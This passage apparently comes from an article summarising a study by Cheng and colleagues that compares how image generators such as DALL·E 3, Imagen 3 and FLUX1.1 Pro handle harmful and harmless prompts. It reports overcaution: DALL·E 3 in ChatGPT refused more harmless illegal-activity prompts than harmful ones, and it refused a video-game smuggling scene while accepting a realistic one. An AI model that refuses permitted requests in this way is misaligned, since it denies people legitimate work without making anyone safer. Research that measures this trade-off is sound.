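| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

"Handled safely" means the generator either refused or drew something harmless. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the researchers kept mainly the harmless prompts that another model tended to refuse. All five generators are also old now.

Safer generators generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across models and types of content. DALL·E 3 handled 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts safely in ChatGPT than through the developer interface, but it also refused 33 points more of the harmless ones. If harmless requests of this kind outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, ChatGPT would refuse about 22 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one it handled safely.

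Some refusals did not improve safety. For prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 per cent of the harmless versions but only 67 per cent of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a scene about drug smuggling in a video game but accepted a realistic version. The safeguards probably reacted to alarming words rather than to what the picture would show.

Handling more harmful prompts safely does not always mean refusing more harmless ones. Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 did better on both counts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E 3's use of language models to judge what a prompt means.
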